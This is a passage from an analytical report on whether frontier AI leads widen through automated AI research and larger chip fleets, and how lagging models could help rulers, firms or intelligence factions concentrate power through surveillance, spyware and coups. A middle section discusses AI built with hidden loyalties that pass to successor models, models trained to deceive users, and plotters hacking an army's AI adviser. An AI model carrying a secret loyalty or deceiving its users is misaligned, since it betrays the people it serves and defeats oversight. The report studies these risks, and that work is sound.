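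*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) uses estimates of training compute for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Compute accounted for 80–90% of the performance of the best models. However, the compute needed to reach a low fixed score on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold among major developers, and almost 8,000-fold when smaller developers were included. That is roughly what one would expect if reaching a fixed threshold takes much less compute over time while reaching the frontier still takes a lot. The study covers less than three years, though, and some of the efficient small models may owe their scores to distillation from larger ones.

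The more recent *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) examines ratings on LM Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. It found that between July 2024 and September 2026 the rating gap between the first and tenth models fell by 53%, and the gap between the first and fiftieth fell by 66%. The number of different developers within 100 points of the leader also more than doubled, so several developers releasing many similar models doesn't explain the narrowing.

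These results show that more developers are near the top, but they don't show that a small budget is enough to get there. The tenth-ranked model could easily come from a company that spends billions. If Arena ratings rise with the logarithm of compute, as chess ratings do, a developer with a fixed budget should have fallen further behind. Either the followers' budgets and methods have nearly kept up with the leader's, or voters have become less able to tell good answers from slightly better ones.

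### What could change the result

The loss law describes models that learn to predict human text. Gundlach and colleagues argue that models converge because this task requires a limited number of abilities, and larger models end up learning rarer and narrower ones. A model trained by reinforcement learning or on AI-generated data can learn things that are not in human text, and may have no similar floor. Gundlach and colleagues say they are unsure whether their argument applies to such models. The concern is realistic, because Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up on most of its measures around the time developers began to train reasoning models with more reinforcement learning.

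Average loss can also hide differences that matter. Very little text requires arithmetic, so a model that can't add has almost the same average loss as one that can, but the difference matters to anyone who needs the model to add. An opponent could look for such gaps and attack where the weaker model is unprepared.

The leader's spending may grow more slowly than in the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the computing cost of the largest training runs at about $500 million and projected $1–10 billion for the next generation. It warned that companies could cut spending sharply if revenue disappoints. Gundlach and colleagues find that a slowdown would hardly affect the gap in loss, because by then the leader's extra spending has little effect on loss.

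If the leader's budget stopped growing after five years in the example, its models would be able to do tasks 2.7 times as long as the small developer's, and that ratio would stay constant instead of reaching 52. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) argues that growth in task length is proportional to growth in compute, so progress on long tasks would slow for everyone too. Using OpenAI's projections of its compute, the paper estimates that models able to do month-long tasks with 80% reliability would arrive seven years later than under a simple extrapolation of the trend.

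Even on a meek metric, developers on small budgets can take a long time to catch up, and longer on harder tasks. Fogelson and colleagues model a developer that has kept GPT-4's training budget since 2023, using METR's older estimate that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every seven months. Calculated using their published constants, the gap between this developer's success rate and the leader's on four-minute tasks peaked at about 10 percentage points in early 2025. The gap peaks at about 34 points in 2026 on one-hour tasks, and at about 47 points around the start of 2028 on four-hour tasks. By 2035 the gap on one-hour tasks has fallen below one point, but the leader can do tasks over 500 times as long. With the faster doubling since 2024, the peaks would come sooner, but the gap would still take longer to close on harder tasks.

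Finally, the argument depends on small developers getting the leader's better algorithms. In experiments with Transformers, Gundlach and colleagues found algorithms that work better at scale. These don't change which measures converge, and Fogelson and colleagues treat them as equivalent to faster growth in the leader's spending. Secret algorithms are a greater problem because they slow the small developer's own progress. But Fogelson and colleagues point out that the small developer will eventually catch up on meek metrics, as long as some shared progress continues.

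How long that takes depends on how much the leader keeps secret. In the worked example, the gap in loss falls to 0.01 after about 21 years. If the leader kept every new algorithm to itself and the small developer benefited only from better hardware, the gap would take about 85 years to fall that far.

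## How automated AI research and larger computing fleets could widen the lead

The argument that small developers catch up depends on everyone benefiting from roughly the same improvements in algorithms. If AI does most of the research, the developer with the best AI might find better algorithms much faster than anyone else, and could keep them secret. It might also have far more chips, which would let it run far more copies of its model. Either advantage could widen a lead that would otherwise stay constant or shrink.

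### The feedback loop

A company that has just trained a strong model can use copies of it to develop the next one. The copies propose experiments, write code, run the experiments and interpret the results. Some experiments reveal better ways to train AI, so the next model is stronger and better at the research.

A mid-sized state can also use a downloaded model to develop better models, which can then continue the research. But its starting model would be several months behind the leading company's, and it would have fewer chips for running the model and its experiments. The leading company gains most because the pace of research depends on both the quality of the model and the number of chips.

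Making researchers faster doesn't make progress faster by the same amount. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from a doubling of overall progress to the speed-up that researchers must be getting:

1. Effective compute grows partly because developers use more chips and partly because they find better algorithms. If algorithms normally account for half the growth, and the supply of chips grows no faster than before, doubling the total means improving algorithms three times as fast. If they account for two-thirds, it means two and a half times as fast.
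2. Researchers need chips to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so that the pace of discovery is proportional to √(labour × experiment compute). With the same chips, tripling the pace then takes nine times as much labour.
3. Ideas get harder to find. Faster research uses up the easy ones sooner, so it takes still more labour to keep up the new pace.

Cotra estimates a roughly tenfold speed-up for researchers, but calls this very uncertain. Anthropic's staff informally report a 12-fold speed-up. A tenfold speed-up is like giving each researcher ten days for every day that passes outside the company. It differs from hiring ten times as many people, who would get in each other's way.

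### What happens to a six-month lead

Suppose a leader is six months ahead of a follower when AI makes the leader's research four times faster. The table shows each developer's progress in months of research at the old pace.

| Months since the speed-up | Leader | Follower that stays at the old pace | Follower that speeds up once it reaches the leader's starting level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
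| 6 | 30 | 6 | 6 |
| 12 | 54 | 12 | 30 |
| 18 | 78 | 18 | 54 |

After six months, the lead equals 24 months of progress at the old pace. But the lag, measured in the usual way, is still six months, because the follower has just reached the level the leader had six months ago.

If a follower then speeds up too, it stops losing ground but stays 24 months' worth of progress behind. If it never speeds up, it is 60 months' worth of progress behind after a year and a half. It is only by then that the measured lag has grown much, to 15 months.

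If the length of task that AI can complete doubles with every 3.6 months of progress at the old pace, a developer with a six-month lead has AI that can complete tasks about three times as long as its rivals' AI can, and a 24-month lead raises that to about 100 times.

### Has the loop started?

The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave METR internal data on its training runs, the scores of unreleased models and interviews with its staff. METR concluded that Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast as before October 2025. Mowshowitz's summary, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), gives the plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, another name for the loop.) METR guessed that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

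Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public data are weaker evidence of acceleration. Mowshowitz notes that the released models alone would fit a single jump at Mythos Preview with no other change of pace, and that the acceleration becomes clear only when the unreleased models are included.

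Anthropic said it made redactions to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". This is a small example of how a developer can keep its lead, since competitors can't copy methods they don't know about.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which is its models' loss before any reinforcement learning, measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the results of 13 models. Loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. This means that the probability the models assigned to the correct next token grew by about 2% a year before the change and by about 17% a year after it. Based on the loss law, one would have expected a slowdown.

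It isn't clear that AI caused this. In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) suggests instead that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated human research at once. The curve bends at the first model that benefited. If gw is right, the steep part reflects a company catching up with its own plans, and the curve should flatten again. The steep part covers less than a year, which is too short to rule this out yet.

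Loss also doesn't reflect what models learn from reinforcement learning, as Kaplan (2026) pointed out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which includes a similar curve for Anthropic.

### Can AI do the difficult parts of research?

AI researchers have to decide which experiments are worth running as well as write code, and a bad choice wastes computing power. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested this ability on eight open-ended research tasks. Each model designed experiments and drew conclusions from them, while the same coding agent did the programming for every model, so that a model couldn't score well just by being a good programmer. Twenty-four human experts attempted the same tasks, with at least two on each, and the best human attempt at each task set the standard.

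Claude Opus 5.5 reached the experts' level with 2.3 times less experimental compute, at about a thirtieth of the cost. The confidence interval for the 2.3 figure runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the compute advantage could be slight. Since December 2025 this efficiency has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before. But the models' final scores have kept doubling about every 14.6 months, so recent models seem to reach a good answer much sooner without ending up with a much better one.

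METR's regular tests show a similar trend on tasks with checkable answers. When Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, the best models could do tasks that take people about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports time horizons of up to 27 hours for the best public models on a new, harder set of tasks, doubling about every 3.6 months.

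Models do worse on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, had models choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. The best model agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers and 50% for guessing. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, gave models the research literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models predicted the broad directions but did far worse on the specific approaches.

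AI now seems better at working through a research problem than at choosing one. That may be enough to speed up a leading company a great deal, since it already has good people to choose the problems. It would help a follower less if the follower had too few such people.

A lead in AI could help with some parts of a power grab much more than others. Epoch AI found that recent acceleration was strongest in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. A computer can also check whether an attempt to break into a network worked, but not whether a general will stay loyal. A leader's AI could therefore improve quickly at hacking while gaining little at judging loyalty.

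### When AI might do most AI research

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during that year. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the group's latest set of forecasts, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. At that point, a company would rather rely entirely on its AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They put the chance that AI can do all office work before 2028 at 35–65%.

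The group reached these dates in several ways. Extending the trend in AI's research judgement gives July or September 2027, extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does gives late 2027, and extending the speed-ups reported by staff gives mid-2028. The group's full model gives February 2027 when it is limited to simulated futures that match METR's finding about Anthropic.

That finding influenced them more than any other evidence. They read it as a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. The new forecasts therefore depend heavily on one estimate about one company, and that estimate has a wide range.

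The group was more cautious at the start of the year. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that AI was progressing at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to 75%. At 65%, the transition from fully automated programming to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They also expected computing budgets and research staff to grow more slowly, which would delay the transition further unless AI made up the difference.

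Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, goes further and rejects the trends behind such forecasts. Naam compares the benchmark trend with data that OpenAI and Google have published on how their staff use AI in real research. For September 2026, Naam calculates that the trend implied a time horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% reliability, while the companies' data implied about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The trend's figure was therefore 133 times OpenAI's and 177 times Google's, and Naam finds that the discrepancy is growing.

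This is a good reason to doubt that AI will soon run long research projects alone, but a weaker reason to doubt that research is speeding up, because a person who hands AI a hundred ten-minute jobs a day can get much more done. Naam had little data from Anthropic, where METR measured the acceleration, and acknowledges that Anthropic may be further ahead. The loop has probably begun at one or more leading companies, but it is quite uncertain whether it will reach the point where people no longer limit the pace of research.

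### More chips, more agents

A leader with no better model than its followers could still run far more AI agents. Suppose a leader and a follower use the same model, perhaps because the follower stole it, and each chip runs one agent. If the leader has a million chips and the follower has 10,000, the leader can run 100 times as many agents.

If the leader and the follower both set their agents to finding a way into a well-defended network, and each agent has a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding one on any given day, the leader can expect to find its first in under two and a half hours and the follower in ten days. If the defender replaces the vulnerable software every week, the follower will find a way in before the change only about half the time.

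For other jobs, 10,000 agents are enough. If a ministry has work for only 5,000 agents, the follower can automate it as completely as the leader could, and the leader's other 995,000 agents give it no advantage there.

The follower's fleet also becomes more useful as running costs fall. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues attributed a threefold yearly gain to better algorithms. At that rate, in a little over four years the follower's 10,000 chips could run a million agents of today's quality, and the leader could run a hundred million.

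A leader with a million chips is realistic. Epoch AI noted in April 2026 that leading companies would soon have data centres with millions of chips, each centre costing tens of billions of dollars, in a construction boom larger than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme at their peaks. Chinese companies face American export controls, and China's own chip-making is behind.

Epoch AI guessed that the overall computing gap between American and Chinese developers had not changed much so far, which would explain why the gap in ability had stayed fairly constant. It thought the computing gap was unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years. Tang Jie, chief executive of Zhipu AI, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening. The longer run is harder to predict, because Chinese companies can rent chips abroad or smuggle them, and China may eventually make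 enough of its own.

A hundredfold gap in agents is also small compared with the gap between a leading company and an ordinary customer. Mowshowitz quotes a rough estimate by the forecaster Peter Wildeford that AI companies run their models with about 10,000 times more compute than the public does.

In April, Epoch AI said that running more of the best AI sped up research by an amount that was perhaps noticeable but not game-changing, and expected that to change within a few years. METR's finding suggests that it changed within months. A company with more chips can now use them to speed up its research, so its lead in AI ability could grow even if its lead in chips doesn't.

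### How far ahead one project could get

Forethought argues that once AI surpasses human experts at AI research, the leading project could make much faster algorithmic progress and gain a huge advantage over its rivals. AI could do in a day the thinking that takes people a month or even a year. Because research in general would speed up, several dangerous abilities might also arrive at about the same time, leaving rivals very little time to prepare for any of them.

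The size of the lead depends on whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder. Suppose the leader takes six months to double the quality of its algorithms, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. The leader would complete five doublings in under 12 months. A follower on the same path but six months behind would then still be working on its first, so the leader's algorithms would be about 32 times better.

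If each doubling instead takes 1.5 times as long as the one before, the leader needs 28.5 months for three doublings. By then, the follower has finished two and is more than halfway through the third, so the lead shrinks even though AI does all the research.

Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth. METR observed no strong diminishing returns at Anthropic, which favours the first case for now. But doubling times can't keep getting shorter forever, and followers will catch up with a leader that runs out of improvements, as happens on a metric with a ceiling.

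### Experiments need chips

A shortage of chips for experiments would probably slow the loop more than anything else. In Cotra's formula, a hundred times more research labour makes discovery only ten times faster if the number of chips stays the same. The gain could be much smaller if AI researchers can't substitute thinking for experiments as well as the formula assumes.

A shortage of chips for experiments slows the leader but doesn't help the follower, which has even fewer chips and a worse model for choosing experiments. If models' efficiency at choosing experiments doubles every three months, a six-month-old model gets a quarter as much from each chip as the leader's current one. A follower with that model and a tenth of the leader's chips could then do a fortieth as much useful experimentation.

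In practice, followers have done much better than this because they copy results instead of repeating the search. If experiments become the main limit on progress, knowing which ones worked becomes more valuable, and followers gain more by stealing that knowledge.

### Leaks and imitation

Lifland and colleagues think that if a company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the weights. Stealing the weights would immediately erase the company's lead in model quality, but the company could pull ahead again because it would still have more chips.

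Slower forms of copying become less effective as the leader speeds up. Epoch AI roughly estimated that it takes three months to train a model with a rival's newly revealed method. A leader doing research at four times the old pace would make what used to be a year's progress in that time.

Ideas may also spread through fewer channels. AI systems that do research presumably don't change jobs or talk to friends at other companies, and a company that needs fewer people has fewer who could leave with its secrets. Rivals could still distill any model that the leader sells, by training their own models on its outputs.

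### Factories are slower than software

A software lead doesn't immediately produce chips, weapons or soldiers. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to operate and that mass production could bring this below $1. But building robots that match people at all physical tasks requires significant further progress, and somebody has to build the factories. This takes years, during which followers can copy the software and other governments can see the factories going up.

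Forethought nevertheless warns that very rapid AI development might let one country dominate all others. Its economy could, for example, outgrow the rest of the world's. A country that produces a quarter of the world's output and begins to grow by 30% a year, while everyone else grows by 3%, would produce more than all other countries combined in just under five years.

If the others adopt the same technology two years later and also grow by 30%, the leading country's share stops rising at about 35%. That would make it more powerful, but still unable to ignore everyone else. It would outgrow the rest of the world only if it kept the technology from spreading for several more years, or if growth kept accelerating so that a two-year delay left the others further and further behind. Keeping the technology from spreading looks difficult if followers stay only months behind in software, but they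 would also need chips, and a country with most of the world's chips might be able to refuse to sell them.

### Selling access or keeping it

Leading companies need revenue from customers to pay for their chips. Selling access lets anyone who can afford it use frontier AI, and it takes chips away from research. As long as companies compete for revenue, a follower can rent much better AI than it could download.

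If AI becomes good enough at speeding up AI research, a company could earn more by using its best model for research than by renting it out, which would give it a reason to keep the model private. Forethought adds that executives or government officials could demand exclusive access, citing security or productivity. The leading company can also cut off customers when they most need access, so rented AI gives them little protection against that company or the government that controls it.

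Companies might also agree to slow down. Kaplan describes a proposal by Pachocki that they adopt common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only once they can better understand and monitor their models. If the leader stopped at such a limit for six months, a follower six months behind would catch up. Slowing down for safety would therefore also spread capability, unless the followers slowed down too.

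### When a lead would be decisive

For a small group to dominate other countries through a lead in AI, several things would have to hold together:

- Faster research continues to pay off despite the limited supply of chips for experiments.
- Rivals fail to steal or copy the results while the gap is opening.
- The lead extends to abilities that defeat an opponent who is resisting, and doesn't stop at tasks on which a lagging model is good enough.
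- The group turns its AI into physical power, or gains control of someone else's, before rivals respond.
- Nobody inside the leading project or its government can stop the group.

The fourth condition looks the hardest to meet. Rival states have nuclear weapons and armies that don't depend on having the best AI, and they would have strong reasons to act if they saw themselves falling behind. Forethought's suggested shortcut is to hack existing military systems. This avoids building new factories but works only on forces that have come to rely on robots and software.

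A group at a leading company or in the government that oversees it wouldn't have to outgrow the rest of the world, or even beat a rival state, to stage a coup at home. Forethought observes that past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. The group would need better AI than the courts, the legislature and the rest of the army had, for perhaps a few months. If the leading company's research runs several times faster than before, a model that others can buy or download six months later may be too weak to help them.

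## What states, firms and factions behind the frontier could do with their AI

A model six months behind the frontier may be enough for a president who wants to hold on to power at home, where few opponents have anything better. It would probably fail against the United States or China, which have stronger models, far more chips and nuclear weapons.

A mid-sized state whose AI lags the frontier might outmatch a neighbour whose AI is even further behind, but only if no frontier power comes to the neighbour's aid. Lagging AI is therefore mainly a danger to people in the same country as whoever controls it.

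The size of that danger depends on what the actor has besides the model. A downloaded model can read, plan and write software, but it doesn't come with soldiers, chips, records about citizens, or any reason for people to obey its owner.

### Routes from AI to political control

Forethought describes three things that would make coups easier once AI surpasses human experts. One is AI that is openly loyal to a leader, which could replace staff who might refuse an order. Such loyalty could arise without a plot. In one scenario, an army under pressure from a rival rushes to buy robots. Their developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority when the two conflict.

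AI could also appear to serve its users while secretly furthering someone else's aims. The head of an AI company could have the company's AI researchers build this secret loyalty into the next generation of models. Those models would build it into their successors, and an army could eventually buy one. Forethought thinks this would be very difficult today, because it takes a lot of technical work that colleagues would notice. Researchers have trained models to deceive users about their aims, but that deception is basic and easy to discover.

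Finally, a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is much better than everyone else's at planning, persuasion, weapons design or hacking.

Forethought connects these factors to several routes to power. The last column of the table is for someone who has only a model that anyone can download.

| Route | What the AI has to do | Would a lagging model be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Fill government offices with AI that obeys the ruler | Do officials' work acceptably | Yes, once published models can do the work |
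| Deploy robot forces that obey one person | Replace soldiers | Only if the ruler also has the robots |
| Hide a loyalty in AI that others adopt | Pass the buyer's tests | Possibly, if the tests are weak |
| Hack an army's automated weapons | Defeat the army's defences | Only if those defences lag too |
| Build a secret arsenal | Design and make weapons before the state notices | Very unlikely |
| Win elections and exploit gaps in the law | Outmanoeuvre opponents | Partly, since opponents can use the same model |

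The most worrying way for a mid-tier actor to seize power is to fill ministries with obedient AI, because this requires no lead in AI capabilities. Only people who already decide what the ministries install could do it, though. Hacking an army or building a secret arsenal would require a large lead over everyone who might intervene.

Forethought counts over 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. Coups have become rarer since, while concern about backsliding has grown. In backsliding, a head of state removes the checks on their power from within the political system. AI could help with this long before it could replace an army, because much of the work is legal drafting, propaganda and watching opponents.

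### Which of these factors the spread of AI removes

When Moonshot publishes a model, every government can get it, but access within a country can still be unequal. A president can install the model throughout the security services without providing it to parliament. Members of parliament can download it themselves, but the security services have the chips to run far more copies.

The spread of advanced AI also makes it easier to get AI that is loyal to a leader. Forethought proposes several safeguards against such loyalty, including rules that developers train into their models, contract terms that a government can't change on its own, and usage logs that somebody reviews. These all depend on the developer keeping control of its model. A government that runs its own copy can fine-tune it to favour the president and delete the logs. A ruler may well prefer a slightly worse model that always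 obeys to a better one that might refuse.

The spread of AI could make secret loyalties more or less of a problem. If there are many suppliers, an army can buy from several so that no single hidden loyalty affects all its systems. But a state that downloads a model is trusting training it didn't see, and few developers publish enough for anyone to check. Forethought includes foreign adversaries among those who might insert a loyalty, and warns that auditors may miss it if their own AI is weaker than the developer's. A copy running offline can't receive new orders from abroad, but it could still give slightly bad advice on questions that involve its maker's interests.

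### Three actors with the same model

Suppose the president of a mid-sized state, its largest mining company and a group of its intelligence officers all download the same model. Their other assets differ greatly.

| | President | Mining company | Intelligence officers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed force | Police and army, if they obey | Security guards | Perhaps a few units |
| Chips | Can buy or requisition them | May own a data centre | Must use the agency's, where others may notice |
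| Data | Police, tax and telephone records | Business and staff records | Whatever the agency collects |
| Legitimacy | Holds office, often by election | No claim to rule | None, unless they can claim to be saving the country |

The president gains the most from the model. Presidents have obvious motives to hold on to power, such as a term limit or possible prosecution after leaving office. Forethought expects new government AI to receive less scrutiny in an emergency, so a war, a pandemic or unrest can provide the opportunity.

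The model provides labour. Forethought points out that governments often have legal powers they don't fully use because they lack the staff. Suppose the country's 10 million people each send 40 messages a day, and the model can check 100 messages for signs of dissent in a single request. At 0.04 cents a request, which is what it cost to have GPT-5.6 Luna answer a hard science question, checking every message would cost $1,600 a day. If one person can read 5,000 messages a day, the same job would take 80,000 people.

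The model's mistakes would make this less useful. If it wrongly flagged one message in a hundred, the police would get 4 million false alarms a day. A separate check of the flagged messages with the same error rate might reduce that to 40,000, still far more than most police forces could investigate. A better model would make fewer mistakes, so the lag does matter. But even an inaccurate system may serve the president's purpose if people who know about it stop writing what they think.

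The president would also need the messages themselves, which means forcing telephone companies to cooperate or getting into people's phones. And if a million people filled the capital, the model couldn't clear the streets, and soldiers could refuse to. Until robots can replace soldiers, a president with a very capable model still depends on the army's consent, although perhaps on fewer officials than before.

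#### A firm without an army

A company might want political control to escape taxes, regulation or a break-up. 80,000 Hours treats great wealth and control over information, as well as force, as routes to power. It notes that no company today earns even 1% of world output, but a mining company can be very large compared with a small state.

Forethought imagines an AI company that automates its own research, earns trillions of dollars and builds a huge industrial base. When the government tries to break it up, its robots manufacture an army of drones. A firm that downloads its AI couldn't earn trillions this way, because its competitors can download the same model, so it would have no monopoly. The model would make lobbying, lawsuits and publicity cheaper for the firm, but also for its opponents.

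A local firm could be more dangerous as a supplier. Most states that build on a foreign model need someone to adapt it to their language, laws and records. A firm that did this for government ministries could hide a loyalty to the firm's owner in the adapted version. It could do so without a frontier model if the ministries tested the system carelessly. The ministries could protect themselves by hiring foreign auditors or buying from two suppliers, provided they did so early enough.

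Even if the trick worked, the company would control advice and paperwork, but the government could still send the police to arrest its owner. A firm without an army is therefore more likely to join someone else's power grab than to lead its own.

#### A faction inside the state

The intelligence officers might act because they fear a purge or have convinced themselves that the elected government is endangering the country. They have to work in secret, and every person they recruit could expose them. If planning the coup took 40 people, each with a 5% chance of giving it away, the plot would have about a 13% chance of staying secret. If AI could do the work of 30 of them, the chance would rise to about 60%.

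Staff work for a coup is probably the most useful thing a lagging model could do for a faction. The model doesn't need to be better than anyone else's, as long as it can do that work. The officers would still need units willing to carry out the coup, and enough cooperation afterwards to run the country.

Coups often succeed by making their success look inevitable, so that potential opponents don't resist. In one of Forethought's scenarios, most of an army relies on a single AI adviser, and plotters hack it so that it tells everyone the coup already has broad support. The plotters need either better hacking ability than the army's cyber defenders or a position that already gives them access to the adviser. A downloaded model wouldn't make them better hackers than the defenders if the defenders had it too, but intelligence officers may well have the access.

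### Facial recognition and protest in China

The best evidence that AI can help a ruler at home comes from Chinese police purchases of facial recognition. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combines records of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with data on nearly 3 million government contracts, including about 28,000 between public security agencies and facial-recognition companies.

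Police bought more of this AI after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (a unit of local government) rose by one standard deviation, purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter.

It is harder to find out whether the purchases worked, because police buy the most AI where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects whether people protest but which no police force can choose. They predicted from weather data, and from whether unrest was occurring elsewhere in China, how much unrest each prefecture should have had. Then they tested whether police AI weakened the connection, using an equation of this form:

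unrest = b1·AI + b2·weather + b3·(weather × AI) + local and seasonal factors

- AI is the amount of facial-recognition AI that the local police had already bought.
- weather is the amount of unrest that the weather would lead one to expect.
- b2 is the effect of such weather where police have an average amount of AI.
- b3 is the change in that effect for each additional standard deviation of AI.

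The estimated effect of protest-prone weather (b2) was 0.92, and one standard deviation more AI reduced it by about a quarter (b3 = −0.23). The reduction was at least half when police had bought both AI and high-resolution cameras. Cameras alone had no detectable effect.

Although the weather is effectively random, the amount of police AI isn't, and prefectures with a lot of it might simply have had more capable governments. Beraja and colleagues checked for this by looking at AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies, and found that it didn't reduce unrest. That makes their interpretation more convincing. The basic estimate of a quarter narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, but passes it when they allow for differences in population.

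They also found that police forces hired fewer people in the year after buying AI, and that more of the new recruits had desk jobs. Forethought worries about this kind of reduced dependence on people, though on a larger scale. The police still needed officers to make arrests and large databases to match faces against. One contract in Heilongjiang Province required a system that covered at least 30 million people.

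The result applies fairly well to a president who already has police, cameras and identity records, and whose opponents have no comparable technology. It applies poorly to the mining company or the intelligence officers. The Chinese Communist Party was firmly in power before it bought any of this technology, and Beraja and colleagues don't claim that its stability depends mainly on AI. They show that AI can help an established ruler suppress protest, but they don't show that it can help anyone take power.

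### Who buys surveillance AI from abroad

In China, companies that won police contracts after local unrest produced about 49% more software over the next two years. They also became about three times as likely to start exporting. The state's demand for political control therefore helped develop products that other governments could buy.

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) lists 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021 in which companies from 36 countries sold surveillance AI to buyers in 136. China accounted for 250 deals and the United States for 215. Among the few deals with a known price, the median was a little over $20 million, which most governments can afford.

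Among the 100 largest economies, mature democracies made about twice as many purchases of surveillance AI on average as autocracies and weak democracies. But mature democracies are richer and buy more advanced technology of every kind. To allow for this, Beraja and colleagues compared trade in surveillance AI with trade in other advanced products, such as those used in robotics and genomics. On that comparison, China was 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy. American sales showed no such tendency.

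More worryingly, autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy surveillance AI from China in years when they had more unrest. When unrest was one standard deviation higher, the chance of a purchase that year was 7 to 10 percentage points higher. Mature democracies didn't show this pattern, and neither group bought more of China's other advanced technology when unrest rose.

Autocracies and weak democracies that bought more Chinese AI during periods of high unrest had larger declines in the fairness of their elections. This comparison covers only 46 countries and doesn't show that the AI caused the decline. Beraja and colleagues suggest that a government's decision to tighten its control may explain both the purchases and the decline. A similar but less certain pattern appears for AI from the United States, so a government that wants these tools can probably get them from more than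 one country.

If governments already buy surveillance systems when protests threaten them, they will presumably acquire language models for the same reason, which can interpret what people write as well as recognise their faces. Downloading a model is also cheaper than buying a surveillance system and doesn't require a willing seller. But a company that sells a surveillance system usually installs it and gets it working, and nobody does this for a government that downloads a model.

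### Spyware and the value of being good enough

Spyware secretly gives its operator access to a phone's messages, camera and microphone. *Why Does the Global Spyware Industry Continue to Thrive?* (Feldstein and Kot, 2023) found that at least 74 governments, 44 of them autocracies and 30 democracies, had bought spyware or tools for extracting data from seized phones between 2011 and 2023. By April 2026, around 100 countries had commercial hacking software, up from 80 in 2023, according to Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (SOFX, *NCSC CEO Warns “Cybersecurity Naivety” Must End*, 2026).

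Most of these governments could not have built the tools themselves, but Feldstein and Kot explain that they didn't have to, because vendors provide training, updates and technical support. Many buyers don't need the best product either. One hacking group based in Pakistan targeted officials and activists with a free program that it had downloaded and slightly modified. Using common tools can also make an attack harder to trace. This fits the idea that a lagging model may be good enough against people who can't defend themselves well.

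Governments have used spyware against political opponents as well as criminals. Journalists identified more than 600 politicians and government officials on a leaked list of phone numbers that customers of the Israeli company NSO Group had selected. In Greece, spyware operators hacked the phone of an opposition leader, Nikos Androulakis. The Citizen Lab's *Targeting Democracy* (2026) reports that someone used NSO's Pegasus spyware this year against the rector of the University of Belgrade, a prominent supporter of Serbia's student protests.

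But buying spyware doesn't make a leader impossible to remove. In Greece, the scandal became public and a court convicted four executives linked to the company that sold the software (Rijtano 2026, *Spied on by governments with Israeli spyware*). Thanasis Koukakis, a journalist whose phone was among the targets, waited almost five years for a ruling that acknowledged what had happened. Rijtano finds that secrecy and obstructed investigations have denied justice to victims in several European countries. The courts still provided some check, although it was slow and incomplete.

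Spyware also produces more material than a small agency can read. AI could read all of it, so the two may be more dangerous together than either alone. A government whose few hundred analysts can closely watch only a few hundred critics could use AI to watch many more.

Attempts to cut off the supply of spyware have had limited success. Feldstein and Kot found that governments switched to other vendors after two leading ones, Germany's FinFisher and Italy's Hacking Team, collapsed or lost most of their business. The United States put NSO on a trade blacklist in 2021 and drove it close to bankruptcy, yet its Pegasus spyware was still in use in Belgrade five years later. Brokers and resellers make the trade harder to control. The Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts* (2026) calls them essential to the supply chain and a gap in current policy. Published AI models should be even harder to cut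 off, because users don't need a vendor once the models are released.

### Money and organisation

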